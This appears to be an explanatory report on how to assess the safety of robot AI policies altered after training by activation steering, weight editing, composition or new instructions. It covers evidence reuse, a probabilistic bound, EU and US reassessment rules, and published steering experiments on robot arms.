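# Validating the safety of behaviours an AI system was never trained to perform

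## How a system comes to do what it was not trained to do

An AI system gets most of its behaviour from training, but people can also produce new behaviour in it afterwards without retraining it. For example, the owner of a robot arm trained to pick up toys and put them on a plate may want it to move more slowly because people now work next to it. Engineers can find a few units in the arm's neural network whose activity is associated with slowness, and hold those units at a fixed value while the arm is running. If the method works, the arm slows down without new data or changes to the network's stored parameters.

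The arm's slow carrying is an *untrained behaviour*, which is something a system does because of an intervention, a composition or an instruction, rather than because training optimized it to do so. The *base system* is the trained system before anyone altered it, joined it to something else or gave it a new instruction. Somebody has to decide whether the slow arm may work beside people, but almost every test on file concerns the base system.

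The example is close to an experiment in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025), which pushed a robot arm's network towards "slow" in this way. In that test, the network computed the slowed movements alongside the ordinary ones, but the arm carried out only the ordinary ones. A robot's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into actions. The policy here was a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers build such models by taking a network already trained on large amounts of images and text and training it further to imitate recorded robot motions.

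### What training leaves behind as evidence

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a training run should give a safety reviewer besides the trained network, using a car's stop-sign detector as its example. It starts from the premise that machine learning replaces a detailed written specification with representative data. Nobody writes down what a stop sign looks like in heavy rain, so a reviewer who wants to know how well the detector will work in rain has to ask which data was used to train and test it.

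The training objective partly explains how a system comes to do what it was not trained to do. Training adjusts the system's parameters to reduce a *loss function*, a number that measures how far its outputs on the training data are from the right ones. Test data resemble the training data without repeating them. Paterson and colleagues want development data for building the model, internal test data for choosing among candidates, and verification data, collected independently of the developers, that over-represent hard but realistic cases. Their detector has to find a stop sign in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres, and the tests vary rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign over stated ranges. The team also records how it gathered the data, what it decided and where the system failed, for instance how thick the fog must be before accuracy drops below the required level. All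 of this contributes to a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The evidence has gaps even when nobody tampers with the system. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, an engineering student's account of six weeks spent training a household robot, describes a policy that predicted held-out data very well while the robot jittered in place. The policy had learned to read the robot's joint positions and continue whatever motion was under way, but not to start one. Its loss function penalized wrong predictions, which turned out to be a poor proxy for failing to tidy the room.

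Evidence from training also loses its value when conditions change. *Distribution shift* means that the situations a system meets in use differ from those in its training data, and robot policies are sensitive to fairly small shifts. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, list clutter, changed lighting, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions among the shifts that make vision-language-action models fail. In their laboratory, a public version of one such model, π0, did not complete a single preliminary trial until they had trained it further on 20 demonstrations from their setup. They also tested a detector that reads the policy's internal state and warns of a coming failure. When they had trained and calibrated the detector only on ordinary runs, it did worse on this robot arm under shifted conditions than a rule that predicts failure every time. It scored 0.41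 against the rule's 0.73 on F1, a measure that counts both missed failures and false alarms. The rule's score was helped by how common failures were, but the result still suggests that knowing how a system failed under earlier conditions is a poor guide to how it will fail under new ones.

Distribution shift usually involves a change in the inputs while the system stays the same. With an untrained behaviour, the system itself may change even though its inputs look just like the training data. A monitor that compared the slow arm's camera images with the training images would not detect the problem.

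### Four routes to an untrained behaviour

Activation steering and weight editing act on different terms of the same sum. The networks behind modern language models and robot policies contain feed-forward layers, and Häon and colleagues write the output of such a layer as

output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ

Each w is a list of numbers that training fixed. Each a is an *activation*, a single number that the layer computes from its current input and that sets how much the matching w contributes.

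*Activation steering* changes a network's activations while it runs. Häon and colleagues pick a small set of units whose w vectors point towards words such as "slow" and overwrite their activations with one constant, the *steering strength*. Other methods add a vector to a layer's output. Anyone who can run the model's code can do this, which for a model with public weights means anyone with suitable hardware. Steering takes effect at once, and the operator can turn it off between movements. Researchers are still developing the approach for general-purpose robot policies, for example in *RoboIRS* (2026). The test results from training do not cover the steered network, because the held-out tests measured a network in which those units followed the input. The steered network computes a different function, possibly from internal states that never arose in training, so even a thousand successful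 trials of the unsteered arm do not test its behaviour under steering.

A robot policy can also be trained to have an adjustable speed. *TempoVLA* (2026) does this by sampling different speeds during training, according to a comparison of methods in *RePace* (2026). The loss function then penalizes errors at those speeds, and the developers can hold back slow episodes for testing. Steering takes less work because it skips this training and testing.

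*Weight editing* changes the w's, or other stored parameters. The editor picks a fact or a habit, locates the layers that seem to carry it, and applies a formula that alters a small part of the parameters so that the model responds differently. This requires write access to the weights, which the developer has, as does anyone who has downloaded an open model. The calculation can finish in seconds or minutes. Unlike steering, the edit persists, so everyone who later uses that copy gets the altered model and may not know it. Editing mainly makes the record of failures out of date, because the logs and test reports describe the parameters before the edit. The original training objective did not govern the change either. An editing formula is typically designed to produce one new response and disturb little else, which is a much narrower objective than the one used in training.

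*Composition* joins separately trained policies, skills, adapters or models so that together they do something none was trained to do. One form is routing, the subject of *SWAP* (2026), in which a selector hands control from one policy to another step by step. Alternatively, one model may feed another. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) put a language model in front of a robot policy without changing the policy's parameters. The language model watches the scene and keeps rewording the instruction, and the policy moves the arm. An integrator needs only the parts and a way to pass outputs between them, so can build a first working version quickly. But the integrator no longer has test data drawn from the same distribution as the inputs each part will now receive. The robot policy had been tested, but not on a sample of the sentences this language model would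 write. On a real arm, an early version of the joined system went ahead with its rewording in 61% of the episodes in which rewording did harm. Calibrating the system on further trials of the two parts together reduced this to 2%. This was a favourable case, because the language model had already learned by trying out phrases on the same policy.

A new *instruction* changes nothing inside the system, and anyone who can type or speak to the robot can give one in seconds, with no engineering knowledge. But the new task has no objective. Training scored the system on certain tasks, and nobody has scored it on this one or written down what failing at it would mean. This gap is easy to miss because the test reports still describe the network in use, which makes this route look like the mildest of the four. Success with a similar instruction is weak evidence that the new one will work. Jeong and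 colleagues observe that instructions with nearly the same meaning can produce drastically different movements. Their example is a robot that leaves some bowls out when told to put the bowls away. Rephrasing the instruction may fix this, but it is hard to know in advance which wording will work. For some requests no wording works, such as asking a robot that can only pick things up and place them to pour from a cup.

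### Degrees of "never trained"

A system may have encountered something similar to a behaviour it was never trained to perform, as the slow arm had. Before steering the arm, Häon and colleagues trained its network on 120 episodes of moving a toy seal, deliberately varying the speed but never labelling it. The network had also been trained earlier on images and text, where slowness is a common idea. They estimate that robot training had repurposed fewer than a quarter of the units they studied to predict actions, and many of the others still represented recognizable concepts. So the steering probably recovered something that was already in the data.

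The household robot in the student's account is further along the scale. After training on 22 tasks, it would back away from a failed grasp, reposition and try again. No demonstration had shown this behaviour, although the demonstrations presumably included the separate movements. Pouring is even further along the scale for a robot that has only ever picked up and placed objects.

If a system probably encountered the parts of a behaviour in training, it is more plausible that the behaviour will work at all, and those parts suggest which existing data might be worth re-examining. It seems sensible for a reviewer to use this likely exposure to choose tests, but not to count it as a test passed, because nobody has measured a separate failure rate for an unlabelled variation in the training data. For the largest models, it may not be possible to confirm the exposure, since few people outside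 the developer can search the training data.

### Verification and validation

Engineers check a product in two ways. In NASA's systems engineering handbook, *verification* shows that a product meets each of its written requirements, and *validation* shows that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. For AI, the US standards agency NIST uses an international definition of validation that also depends on "a specific intended use or application". Machine learning practitioners use the word differently. Their "validation loss" is the error on held-out data during development, and it can be very low in a system that fails at its intended purpose, as it was for the household robot that jittered on the spot.

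A system can pass verification and still fail validation. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a thesis on robots that turn instructions into plans, notes that a plan can satisfy its specification while pursuing the wrong object. Suppose the slow arm is required to keep its gripper below a certain speed. A few measurements are enough to check this, but the arm may still be no safer to stand next to, since it could hold a heavy object above someone's hand for twice as long, or stop halfway. Häon and colleagues similarly warn that a group of units chosen for "slow" can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

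How reliable a system must be also depends on its intended use. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. For an untrained behaviour, there may not even be a requirement to verify against, because nobody had thought of the behaviour when the requirements were written.

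### DARPA's judgement of current methods

Most robots at work today do not raise this problem. Rachman and colleagues write that most of the roughly 5 million industrial robots in use repeat a single job, such as spray-painting cars. Engineers can test such a robot on that job. The problem arises with robots that accept any request a person makes. DARPA, the US defence research agency, considers current assurance methods inadequate for robots that run on *foundation models* (large networks that learn from very broad data) and follow natural-language directions in open surroundings. It set up a research programme on the problem, Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments (SAFRON), and took proposals until 13 January 2025.

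DARPA's call for proposals, *Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments (SAFRON)*, gives reasons for this judgement. Formal verifiers, which prove mathematically that a network has some property, work in narrow settings and do not scale to large models. Existing training and alignment methods are not very robust. No method covers the complex behaviours and situations that such a robot may meet in an unconstrained environment. DARPA asks how, and to what extent, anyone can assure that these robots will behave "only as directed and intended". It also welcomes negative results, such as a proof that, for every robot of a certain kind, some short instruction will produce a given behaviour.

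This funding call states the opinion of an agency that has a reason to stress unsolved research problems, and it is almost two years old. But its criticism of formal verifiers has independent support from Paterson and colleagues, who also report that these techniques do not scale to the networks in many industrial applications. They confine their own method mainly to conventional components such as image classifiers and set generative models aside. The funding programme is small, with each award providing between $100,000 and $300,000, enough for about one researcher for a year.

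SAFRON helped fund *SWAP* and the work of Jeong and colleagues, who did obtain the kind of guarantee DARPA was asking for. They can set a limit on how often their system goes ahead with a harmful rewording, and in their tests it roughly kept to that limit. The guarantee holds only while the system is used in conditions similar to those of the calibration trials.

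## Stating the behaviour and deciding which earlier evidence still applies

A reviewer can check a safety claim only against a written statement of the behaviour. The statement needs a *target effect*, which is the change in behaviour that the owner wants, and an *operating domain*, which is the conditions under which the owner means to use the behaviour and for which the evidence will hold. It should also list the hazards, the unacceptable outcomes, and a tolerable rate for each kind of failure.

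From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will require manufacturers selling machines in Europe to follow much the same steps. In a risk assessment, they must set the limits of the machine (including misuse they can readily predict), identify the hazards, estimate how severe and how probable an injury would be, and decide whether to reduce the risk. They must remove hazards through design if they can, add protective measures if they cannot, and rely on warnings only for the remaining risks.

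For the slow arm, the statement might look like this. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Entry | The slow arm |
|---|---|
| Alteration | A named set of units held at one steering strength, with exact versions of the weights, the steering code and the arm's controller |
| Target effect | The gripper stays below 0.25 metres per second while carrying, and the toy still reaches the plate within 20 seconds |
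| Operating domain | One bench, indoor lighting, a fixed list of toys and instructions, one trained adult within reach |
| Hazards | A hand caught between gripper and bench; full speed because the steering had no effect; a dropped toy; an arm stuck halfway across the bench |
| Unacceptable outcomes | Contact with a person above a stated force; movement outside a marked area; movement after a stop command |
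| Tolerable failure rate | Late delivery: 1 carry in 100. Over the speed limit: 1 in 10,000. Any unacceptable outcome: 1 in 100,000 |

The target effect includes a time limit because a frozen arm would also satisfy the speed limit. The operating domain includes a person, unlike the base system's domain, and this difference matters as much as the steering. Some of the hazards come from slowness itself. A slow arm spends longer near the worker's hand, and it looks harmless, so a worker may reach in more readily. The hazards also include predictable misuse, such as a supervisor turning up the steering strength because the arm still seems quick.

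Two of the unacceptable outcomes come from the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which forbids certain learning machines to act beyond their "defined task and movement space" and requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once someone has told it to. At 400 carries a day, the rates in the table allow four late deliveries a day, one breach of the speed limit every 25 working days, and about one unacceptable outcome in a working year. An owner who finds that last figure too high should lower it before testing starts, because people who set a rate after seeing the results tend to choose one that the results meet.

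### Sorting the earlier evidence

The base system comes with a file of test results, some of which still apply. The reviewer should ask what each result depended on, and whether the alteration or the new operating domain changed any of those things. European product law has a similar principle. According to the think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the European Commission's handbook on product rules exempts a modified product from repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. It is difficult to work out which aspects a modification has left unaffected.

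The emergency-stop and brake tests still apply because they depended on the motors, the brakes and the controller, and steering changes none of these. The reviewer should keep using the stopping distance measured at full speed, since the arm will return to full speed if the steering code crashes. The camera calibration also still applies.

A speed limiter in the controller is a less obvious case. If engineers tested it with arbitrary commands, the result still applies, because it doesn't depend on which policy sends the commands. If they only saw it work while running the base policy, the result covers only the commands that policy happened to send. Timeouts also need rechecking, even if they passed their tests. A watchdog that halts the arm when a carry takes longer than ten seconds will now interrupt ordinary slow carries and leave the arm stretched across the bench.

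Success rates from the base arm's trials no longer count as measurements of this arm. The frequencies in the failure log no longer apply either, but the log is still a good list of things to test. If the robot has a failure detector that reads the policy's internal state, like the one Rajaprakash and colleagues tried, its calibration is probably no longer valid, because steering overwrites some of the numbers the detector may rely on. Records of the training data are still accurate and can suggest tests.

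The risk assessment of the workspace presumably assumed that nobody stood at the bench. The owner's new plan, not the steering, made that assumption false, so the assessment would need redoing even if nobody had altered the network.

The answers differ for the other routes. After a weight edit, results about the layers before the edited one still hold for any given image, although an arm that moves differently will also record different images. With a new instruction, the success rates need to be questioned, because they depended on the instructions used in the trials.

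When AI systems are combined, evidence about one component can stop applying even though nobody has changed that component. CERRE gives the hypothetical example of a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's surgical risk. Its score feeds a system that recommends anaesthetic doses and another that monitors patients on the ward for deterioration, with tighter alarm thresholds for those at high risk. The vendor of the risk estimator then recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. A "high-risk" score now refers to a different group of people, so the two downstream systems may receive inputs outside the range on which their makers validated them. The ward alarm may get worse without any change to its own software. The same problem can arise wherever one component's output feeds another, so the reviewer has to ask about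 a component's inputs as well as the component itself.

Earlier evidence also stops applying when a model keeps learning after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that the model's evaluations end up describing a system that no longer exists. It suggests several remedies, including "drift bounds", which limit how far a deployed system may move from its evaluated state before it must be re-evaluated. The article doesn't derive such a limit and acknowledges that the idea is undeveloped. For a policy that acts step by step, though, we can derive one from elementary probability.

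### A bound on how far old trials carry over

Suppose a policy chooses each action at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state (everything relevant to the choice, including any memory the policy has). The *total variation* between two policies in a given state is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same group of actions. For example, suppose that in some state both policies either close the gripper or leave it open. If the base policy closes it with probability 0.700 and the altered policy closes it with probability 0.701, the total variation in that state is 0.001.

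If the total variation distance between the two policies is at most ε in every state, we can draw an action from each so that the two actions differ with probability at most ε. Each action still follows its own policy's distribution. With probability equal to the overlap of the two distributions, which is at least 1 − ε, we draw one action from the overlap and use it for both policies.

Imagine two arms, one under each policy, starting from the same state. Pair their actions in this way, and give both arms the same luck in everything else, such as whether a toy slips. At the first step they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − ε. If they do, they arrive in the same state, and the argument repeats. The two runs are therefore identical for all T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. Identical runs either both fail or both succeed, so the failure probabilities can differ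 only because of runs that came apart:

|P(altered policy fails) − P(base policy fails)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T

An arm that chooses 25 actions a second makes 500 choices in a 20-second carry. With ε = 0.001 and T = 500, the right-hand side is about 0.39. If the base arm failed in 1% of its trials, the altered arm might fail in up to about 40%, so the old trials are almost worthless as evidence about it. To keep the difference within the behaviour statement's 1 in 100,000, ε would have to be about 0.00000002.

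No tighter limit follows from ε and T alone. If a base policy never fails, and an altered policy behaves identically except that it flings the toy away with probability 0.001 at each step, the altered policy fails in 39% of 500-step runs, which is the most the bound allows. That figure is a worst case rather than a forecast, because most departures in practice will be milder and a robot may recover from them, as the household robot did when it backed away from a failed grasp and tried again. The altered arm may well be as reliable as the old one, but finding out will require new trials.

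The bound also assumes that both arms face the same surroundings, so it cannot be used to apply evidence from an empty bench to a bench with a person at it. It is also uninformative about the slow arm's movements. The owner wants different movements at nearly every step, so if the steering works, ε is close to 1, and so is the bound. The bound is more useful for alterations that should leave most behaviour alone, such as checking the other habits after a weight edit meant to change one.

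For those cases, engineers can get a version of the bound from old logs. The proof compares the policies only while their runs still coincide, and until then both arms are in states that the base policy reaches. So T times the average total variation over the states in base runs is also an upper limit on the difference in failure rates. An engineer can feed logged observations to both networks and compare the action probabilities without moving the arm. This takes little effort, and a large average is enough reason to set the old trials aside. A small average is weaker evidence, because a thousand logged runs will probably contain no example of a state that arises once in 10,000 runs. It also doesn't show which *side effects*, meaning unwanted changes from the same alteration, the remaining difference contains, so engineers need to measure those separately.

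### Why a small change inside the network can mean a large ε

The size of the alteration is not a sound basis for estimating ε. Changing only 20 units out of many thousands, or 0.01% of the weights, does not guarantee that the policy stays nearly the same.

Overwriting an activation a with a constant c changes the layer's output by (c − a)w, where w is the list of weights that multiply a, so the size of the change depends on what the activation would have been. A steering strength of 0.5 has little effect if the activation would have been 0.4, but it removes almost all of the unit's contribution if the activation would have been 8. The effect of a weight edit also depends on a. Adding a small amount d to w changes the output by a × d, which is negligible on most inputs but large on the few where a is large, and a test set may not include those few.

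Later layers can then amplify the difference. If each of 20 layers can stretch it by a factor of up to 1.5, the final difference may be more than 3,300 times the initial one. Networks often damp differences instead, but a reviewer cannot assume that without measuring it.

A small change in scores can change which action a policy takes. Suppose a policy always takes the action with the highest score, and "hold" scores 2.01 while "release" scores 2.00. Adding 0.02 to the score for "release" makes the arm drop the toy, and the total variation distance between the old and new policies in that state jumps from 0 to 1.

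Total variation can also be large when the physical change is trivial. Suppose a policy aims at a point with normally distributed random error, and the standard deviation is 1 millimetre. Moving the aim by 0.0025 millimetres is enough to give ε = 0.001, and over 500 steps the bound then allows the failure rate to differ by 0.39. A reviewer might reasonably object to this and prefer a measure that treats nearby movements as nearly the same. But that requires an argument that nearby movements lead to nearby outcomes, and the argument is weakest at the moment of contact, when a slightly different finger position can decide whether the grip holds.

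### When the law reopens an assessment

Regulators have to answer a cruder version of the same question when they decide which changes to a system require a new assessment. Existing rules use quite different triggers, so a change that makes the system a new product under one rule may not require reassessment under another.

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must go through a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements, after a "substantial modification" (European Union, 2024). High-risk systems include those used for recruitment and many medical devices. According to CERRE, a substantial modification is a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

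This test depends on what a change does, not on the technique used, so it can cover steering, a weight edit or even a new prompt. CERRE suggests that official guidance should list revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities, and interventions that make a model unlearn something, among the changes that may matter. As of June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines. The definition fits composition poorly. In the hospital example, the risk of the whole pathway changed, although arguably no single system had undergone a substantial modification. The definition also works badly for general-purpose systems, which usually have no initial assessment to serve as a baseline.

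The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force in July 2026. It postponed the requirements that an assessment would check, to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but did not change the definition of a substantial modification. It also took machinery out of most of the AI Act, so the Act's rule on new assessments no longer applies to the AI in a robot arm. The Commission must instead add equivalent safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

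A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes legally responsible for it as the new provider. The European Union's amending regulation then requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. Without this information, the new provider may be unable to tell what an old test result depended on, and therefore whether it still applies.

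For general-purpose AI models, the main trigger is the amount of compute used in the modification. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm summary of the Commission's 2025 guidelines, explains that a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives fallback thresholds of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models in the most capable class and a third of 10²³ for the rest.

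Steering uses far less compute than the threshold. Running text through a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment. Finding a steering direction in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each, would therefore take about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. Even the lower fallback is more than 20 million times that. Weight edits that finish in minutes also fall far below it, and a new instruction needs no training compute. The threshold therefore covers heavy retraining but none of the four routes in their usual form, however much they change what the model does.

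The threshold determines who has a provider's duties, and the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* says it is intended to spare those who make minor changes. The guidelines are also not legally binding. But computation is a poor proxy for whether safety evidence still holds, and a company that stays under the threshold should not assume it can rely on the developer's tests. When the original provider develops a model further, however, the European Commission (2025) treats that work as part of the same model's life, and it expects providers of models with systemic risk to keep assessing that risk throughout. The same edit could therefore be covered by a continuing assessment if the developer makes it but by none if a customer does.

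The US Food and Drug Administration can authorize a *predetermined change control plan* for a medical device, in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what benefits and risks it foresees. The maker can then make those changes without a new submission. The AI Act (European Union, 2024) makes a similar allowance for systems that continue to learn, provided that the provider determined the changes in advance and had them assessed. This approach would suit steering that an operator adjusts often. The maker could declare a range of strengths for named units, specify the trials that each new setting must pass, and return to the regulator only when it wants to leave the range.

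Such a plan cannot cover what nobody anticipated, which includes most of what users will ask a general-purpose robot to do. It can also examine too little. In CERRE's hospital example, a change plan covered the update to the risk estimator, but the problems arose in other vendors' systems.

In Europe, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will apply to the slow arm itself, and it has its own definition of a substantial modification. The change may be physical or digital, the manufacturer must not have foreseen it, and it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. Steering fits these conditions well, but the hazard or risk must also require either guards or protective devices that involve changes to the existing safety control system, or measures to secure the machine's stability or strength. If the owner of the slow arm has to add a sensor that detects hands and connect it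 to the safety controls, the modification probably counts, and the owner takes on the manufacturer's obligations. If the steering makes the arm drop things more often and the sensible response is to abandon the steering, the definition may not apply. People who modify a machine for their own non-professional use are exempt, including a hobbyist with an open model and a robot arm at home.

The regulation has separate rules for machine learning that performs a *safety function*, meaning one that serves to reduce a risk and whose failure could increase it. Stricter assessment procedures apply to safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and to systems of this kind built into a machine. The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term seems to describe systems that keep learning while in use, which would exclude the arm, whose weights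 are fixed. The testing company Intertek (2025) reads it more broadly, as covering any model that learned its behaviour, even if its weights no longer change. Intertek sells assurance services for AI and so benefits from the broad reading, but that reading is possible, and a cautious owner would allow for it.

On that reading, how strictly the steered network must be assessed depends largely on why the owner wants the arm to be slow. A policy that puts toys on plates performs no safety function. But if the owner relies on the steering to protect the person at the bench, slowness is a protective measure, and the steered network may need the stricter assessment. The owner could avoid this by enforcing the protective speed limit in the arm's ordinary controller and using steering only to change how the arm moves below that limit.

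## Testing whether activation steering produces the intended behaviour

New trials of the slow arm first have to show that the steering has the intended effect and that the chosen neurons (the "units" of the earlier example) caused it. In published tests, steering has sometimes changed behaviour as intended, sometimes had no effect, and sometimes had the opposite effect.

### The operation

The simplest form of steering adds a vector. If h is the list of activations at some point in the network, engineers replace it with

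h′ = h + αd

where d is a fixed direction and α is the steering strength. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a widely used way to find d. Engineers run the network on two sets of inputs, one that expresses the wanted concept and one that does not, and subtract the average activations of the second set from those of the first.

The slow arm uses the other form, which fixes chosen neurons at a steering strength c. Each neuron contributes the change (c − a)w described earlier, so for a set S of neurons the layer's output changes by

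Δ = Σ (c − aᵢ)wᵢ, summed over the neurons i in S

Adding a vector shifts the activations by the same amount for every input, while setting neurons to a fixed value erases the information they carried about the scene. A strength of 10 in one method is therefore not comparable to a strength of 10 in the other, so a test record should include the operation, the layers, and the exact neurons or direction.

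Some methods steer only when they need to. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fit a linear formula, ŷ = v·h + b, that estimates a feature such as speed from the activations. When the estimate exceeds a permitted maximum M, they add

u = (M − ŷ)v / ‖v‖²

which is the smallest shift that brings the estimate down to M. We can check this by putting h + u into the formula: the estimate becomes ŷ + (M − ŷ) = M. The algebra guarantees the estimate, but only a trial can show whether the arm slows down.

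### Choosing neurons by the words they promote

Häon and colleagues find neurons for a concept without collecting any examples of it. Each neuron's weights have the same form as the network's final output, so they can see which words the neuron would make more likely. One neuron promotes "slow", "slowest" and "calm". For the robot tests, they picked the six neurons whose top ten words most often contained a keyword and fixed their activations at 10.

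The group names don't fully describe the neurons in them. The keywords for the "slow" group were "slow" and "safe", and three of its six neurons mainly promote words about safety. Two of the six "low" neurons also promote "high".

Häon and colleagues first tested the method in simulation on OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters. They used ten multi-step tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks, and ran each task ten times. They steered groups of 10 or 20 neurons at six strengths from 2 to 20. The gripper moved about 28% further on average with "fast" neurons than with "slow" ones, although the effect ranged from negligible to large. Because this compares two steered versions, the result could have been the same if the "slow" neurons worked and the "fast" neurons did nothing.

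The physical tests showed roughly that pattern. A UR5 arm running another model, π0-FAST, lifted a toy penguin into a basket or moved a toy seal to a plate, with ten runs for each variant. Steering with the "low" neurons produced the lowest lifts, and steering with the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements per step. Steering with the "high" or "fast" neurons produced results similar to those of the unsteered arm. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already have represented its ordinary motion as high and fast.

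Another explanation, less favourable to steering, is that forcing any six neurons to an unusual value weakens movement in general, and weak movement tends to be both low and slow. Häon and colleagues tested for this by fixing six random neurons at the same strength, which changed little. But they used the same six random neurons throughout. If one random group in five lowered the arm, testing only one group would miss this 80% of the time.

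They also compared steering with asking the model for the behaviour. The instructions "low place penguin in basket" and "slow safe place seal on blue plate" had less effect than steering. However, the model's final training on this arm had used one fixed sentence for each goal, and neither new instruction is natural English, so a better-worded request might have worked as well as steering.

The training data already contained slow carries of the seal and 25 low lifts of the penguin, all unlabelled. The successes are therefore no evidence that steering can create a variation the arm has never practised.

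The other limit is that the arm never carried out the slowed movements in the speed test, so the steered network kept receiving images of an arm moving at its ordinary pace. In use, it would receive images of the slowed movements, which would affect its next commands. The steered arm might carry the toy slowly and steadily, or it might hesitate in front of the toy and never close its gripper, and this test can't show which would happen. The height test did execute the steered actions, but Häon and colleagues don't report how often the steered arm completed its task.

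### Stronger steering and failed tasks

In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) counted completed tasks while trying to make OpenVLA carry objects higher or move faster. They used 40 simulated tasks from four LIBERO suites, with 20 runs per task. They compared fixed steering strengths of 5, 10 and 20 with two controllers that adjust the strength during a run. They call this system CTRL-STEER. The table averages their results over the four suites.

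| Steering | Mean height (cm) | Task success, height steering | Mean speed (cm/s) | Task success, speed steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 71.4% | 14.2 | 71.4% |
| Fixed at 5 | 79.1 | 70.8% | 14.4 | 71.6% |
| Fixed at 10 | 79.0 | 71.3% | 14.1 | 57.9% |
| Fixed at 20 | 75.6 | 27.4% | 12.3 | 1.8% |
| Formula controller | 79.1 | 71.0% | 14.3 | 72.5% |
| Learned controller | 78.7 | 73.9% | 14.2 | 76.1% |

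Strengths of 5 and 10 barely changed the average height, and a strength of 20 severely impaired task performance. It also lowered the mean height in all four suites, by between 1 and 11 centimetres, although the aim was to raise it. The choice of neurons may partly explain this. Babu and colleagues looked for neurons that promote any of six direction words, including both "up" and "down", whereas Häon and colleagues used a separate group for each direction, so the experiment does not exactly repeat the earlier one.

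Babu and colleagues argue that mean gripper height is a poor measure because the gripper has to spend part of every run near the table. They add the 95th percentile of height and the "area above threshold", which sums the gripper's height above a set level over the whole run. At a steering strength of 20, the area rose in two suites and fell in two, but the 95th percentile rose in only one.

The measures disagreed more on X-VLA, another robot model. Fixed steering at 20 nearly quadrupled the area, from 162 to 627, but lowered both the mean and the 95th percentile and cut task success from 59% to 25%. The area probably grew because failed runs last longer. An arm that never finishes keeps adding to the area until time runs out, even if it hovers no higher than before. Dividing the area by the length of the run would remove this effect.

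The formula controller is a PID controller, a type that industry uses widely to hold temperatures and motor speeds steady. At each step t it calculates an error eₜ, the target value minus the current one, and sets

strengthₜ = 4.0 eₜ + 0.5 (sum of errors so far) + 1.0 (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

within limits of 0 and 20. The first term responds to the present error, the second builds up if the error persists, and the third reacts to how quickly the error is changing. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) applies feedback to language models. For the robot, feedback should help when the right strength changes during a task. In one example, a robot has to put a mug in a microwave, and fixed steering lifts the mug into the top of the oven.

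The other controller is a small policy that learns by trial and error to set a separate strength for each of ten neurons. Its reward combines the gripper's height or speed with task completion.

Both controllers kept task success close to the unsteered level or above it. Babu and colleagues conclude that the controllers also maintained the desired steering, but the averages in the table do little to support that. On LIBERO, the controllers seem to have preserved task success mostly by leaving the arm's behaviour as it was. Results were better on a second set of simulated tasks, from BridgeData V2, where the learned controller raised average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 centimetres per second and success rose from 40% to 48.9%.

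The learned controller also brings back the optimization that steering was supposed to avoid. Someone has to write a reward and train a new controller for every task, so the resulting behaviour is no longer strictly untrained. This helps a reviewer in some ways, because they can examine the stated objective and the training record. But the reward may be a poor proxy for what the owner wants, as the household robot's loss function was.

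Evidence on other robot models conflicts. Buurmeijer and colleagues report that their correction kept the model π0.5 closer to set limits without reducing task performance, both in simulation and on a real arm. In *DiMaS*, Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 and a smaller model, SmolVLA, with plain vector addition, reworded instructions and a method based on that correction. All three were unreliable in their simulations, and attempts to increase a feature often moved it in the same direction as attempts to decrease it.

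Khayatan and colleagues offer an explanation for why a direction in a model's activations can accurately indicate speed without controlling it. In SmolVLA, a linear classifier could separate fast-movement activations from slow-movement ones almost perfectly, but shifting the fast ones along the same direction did not make them resemble the slow ones, because the two groups are spread out differently.

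Khayatan and colleagues' method replaces the single direction with a map that matches fast activations to slow ones, and moves each activation only halfway to its match. On long tasks this reduced speed, but the success rate fell from 96% to 90%. The disagreement remains open because each team has an interest in its own method, and Khayatan and colleagues tested their own version of the rival method. In the meantime, steering towards both "faster" and "slower" is a useful check. If both slow the arm down, the steering is probably disturbing the policy rather than controlling its speed.

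### Transfer to another model

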